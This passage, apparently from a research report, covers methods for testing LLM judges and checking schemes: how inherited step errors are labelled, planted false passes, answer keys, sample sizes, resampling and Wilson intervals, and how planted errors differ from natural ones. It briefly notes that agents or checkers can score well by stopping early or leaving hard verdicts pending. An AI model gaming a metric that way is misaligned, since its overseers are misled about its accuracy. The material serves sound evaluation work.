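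Published benchmarks label inherited errors differently. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a step that only restates an earlier mistake can count as correct, but a step that draws a conclusion from it counts as wrong and is given the original error's type. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) marks every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

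The choice can change the results. Fan and colleagues used step labels from language models to help choose the best of eight attempts at a task. When they dropped the rule about dependent steps, the success rate fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks. If so, the rise amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance.

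### Finding the earliest error

ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, has 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, according to *NCV* (2025). Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. These labels can be used to test whether a judge finds where an error enters, but not to measure how far it spreads, because they don't cover errors that later steps inherit.

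AgentProcessBench extends this approach to agents that use tools. People labelled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 records of agents' work as correct, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but it identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of records. The planted-error test needs one label to show where the fault enters and labels on the other steps to count the resulting errors.

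Averaging scores over steps can also favor systems that give up early. The smallest agent that Fan and colleagues studied completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it often stopped before it could make more mistakes. A checking scheme that leaves every difficult verdict pending could look accurate for the same reason, so the team should report the share of pending verdicts with the error rates.

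### Checking the test itself

*Fault injection* means deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether it recovers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives advice on using it to test agents that crash partway through a task. Most of that advice also applies to checking schemes, where the planted fault is a wrong verdict rather than a crash.

The team should first write down what it expects, such as "reopening will correct at least 80% of inserted false passes and overturn no more than 2% of right verdicts". It then needs to confirm that each planted error took effect. An inserted verdict must have appeared in the instructions of every checker who was supposed to accept it. If it didn't, the run is invalid and doesn't count as a recovery.

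In Gurram's experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. Its error rate was 94.9% without the planted mistake and 95.4% with it. An earlier analysis had nonetheless treated the model as rejecting 95% of such mistakes.

Jarmak also warns that the test setup must not help the system recover. Whoever runs the reopening arm must not know which verdicts the team inserted, and the dependency record must come from the scheme itself. Sound outputs should go through the same procedure, so that undergoing it doesn't reveal a planted error and the team can count the correct verdicts that reopening overturns.

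One control should be designed to fail. If the software forces checkers to accept a false pass, a later verdict that depends entirely on that pass must be wrong. If the later verdict is right, either the software isn't keeping earlier verdicts fixed or the answer key contains a mistake.

Scoring against an answer key is safer than relying on another LLM judge. On the pairs where Gurram's rule-based program found a 22-point rise in errors, a panel of three LLM judges found a rise of only 2.5 points. The judges had task descriptions instead of the correct answers, and they marked most answers wrong with or without the planted mistake. But answer keys can also be wrong. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the program could verify, the tool calls stored as correct contradicted the question, so Gurram rebuilt the key from the questions.

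### How many planted errors are enough

For *n* independent planted errors, with one later verdict scored for each, the 95% interval around *t* extends in each direction by roughly

1.96 × √(t × (1 − t) / n)

With *t* at 0.5 and 100 errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or 9.8 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 40% and 60%. Halving the margin takes 400 errors.

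Yu and colleagues also chose 100 measurements per agent as a practical number. The spread of their estimates was about a fifth as large with 100 measurements as with five, and taking 150 reduced it only slightly more.

Errors planted in the same output provide less information than errors planted in separate outputs, because they share a subject, a writing style and often a checker. If one section is confusing, checkers may miss every error in it. The earlier formula for correlated judges applies here. If the team plants 100 errors in 20 outputs, five in each, and results from the same output have a correlation of 0.3, the errors count as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45 independent errors. The margin of error grows from 9.8 points to 14.5. *ProReviewer* (2026) avoided this problem by using 115 research papers with one planted error each. The best automated reviewer caught 27% of the errors,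 with a margin of about eight points.

Running the same planted error in five orders, or scoring ten later verdicts that rely on it, doesn't produce independent errors either. The team can allow for all of this by *resampling*. It draws whole outputs at random, with repeats allowed, keeps every result from a chosen output together, and recalculates *t*. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the *t* values gives the interval. Gurram resampled tasks this way because several models had attempted the same ones.

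Comparing two arms on the same outputs gives a more precise result than using a different set for each. Suppose a later verdict is wrong only under fixed verdicts in 25 of 100 outputs, and only under hints in 10. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 26. That would be good evidence that fixing verdicts carries more errors forward, but the interval is too wide to estimate precisely how many more.

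The simple formula works badly for very low rates such as *e*, but a Wilson interval suits rates near 0% or 100%. If checkers make two mistakes in 100 independent verdicts, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Because that range is so wide, the team needs many more ordinary verdicts than planted errors, though ordinary runs produce them quickly.

The full design needs six runs per output in each of the three arms that use earlier verdicts, and two in each of the other two arms. That makes 22 runs per output in each order, or 6,600 runs for 100 outputs in three orders. A trial with ten outputs would expose most faults in the set-up before the team runs the rest.

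### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to insert mistakes into correct solutions to school mathematics problems and to adjust the later steps to match. When GPT-4o then judged solutions step by step, it labelled 75.3% of steps correctly in solutions with inserted mistakes, but only 53.8% in solutions where another model had made its own mistakes. All the other models they tested also did better on the inserted mistakes. Natural errors are probably harder to catch because the system that made them has already treated them as plausible. That reason still applies, although the models date from 2024 and the gap may have changed.

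The outputs will also contain errors that nobody planted, and a checker shouldn't be penalized for finding one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors, five in each piece of work, and counted any finding that matched none of them as a false alarm, even if it was correct. An expert should review each unmatched finding before the team scores it, and add any real errors to the answer key.

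The team should also collect outputs that passed an earlier review but were later found to contain faults. It can run them through the same five arms, with the old false pass as the inserted verdict, and report the results separately. Even 30 such cases could reveal a large gap between the catch rates for planted and natural faults. If an arm catches 75% of planted faults but only 45% of natural ones, its false-pass rate on natural faults is 55%, more than twice the 25% measured with planted ones.
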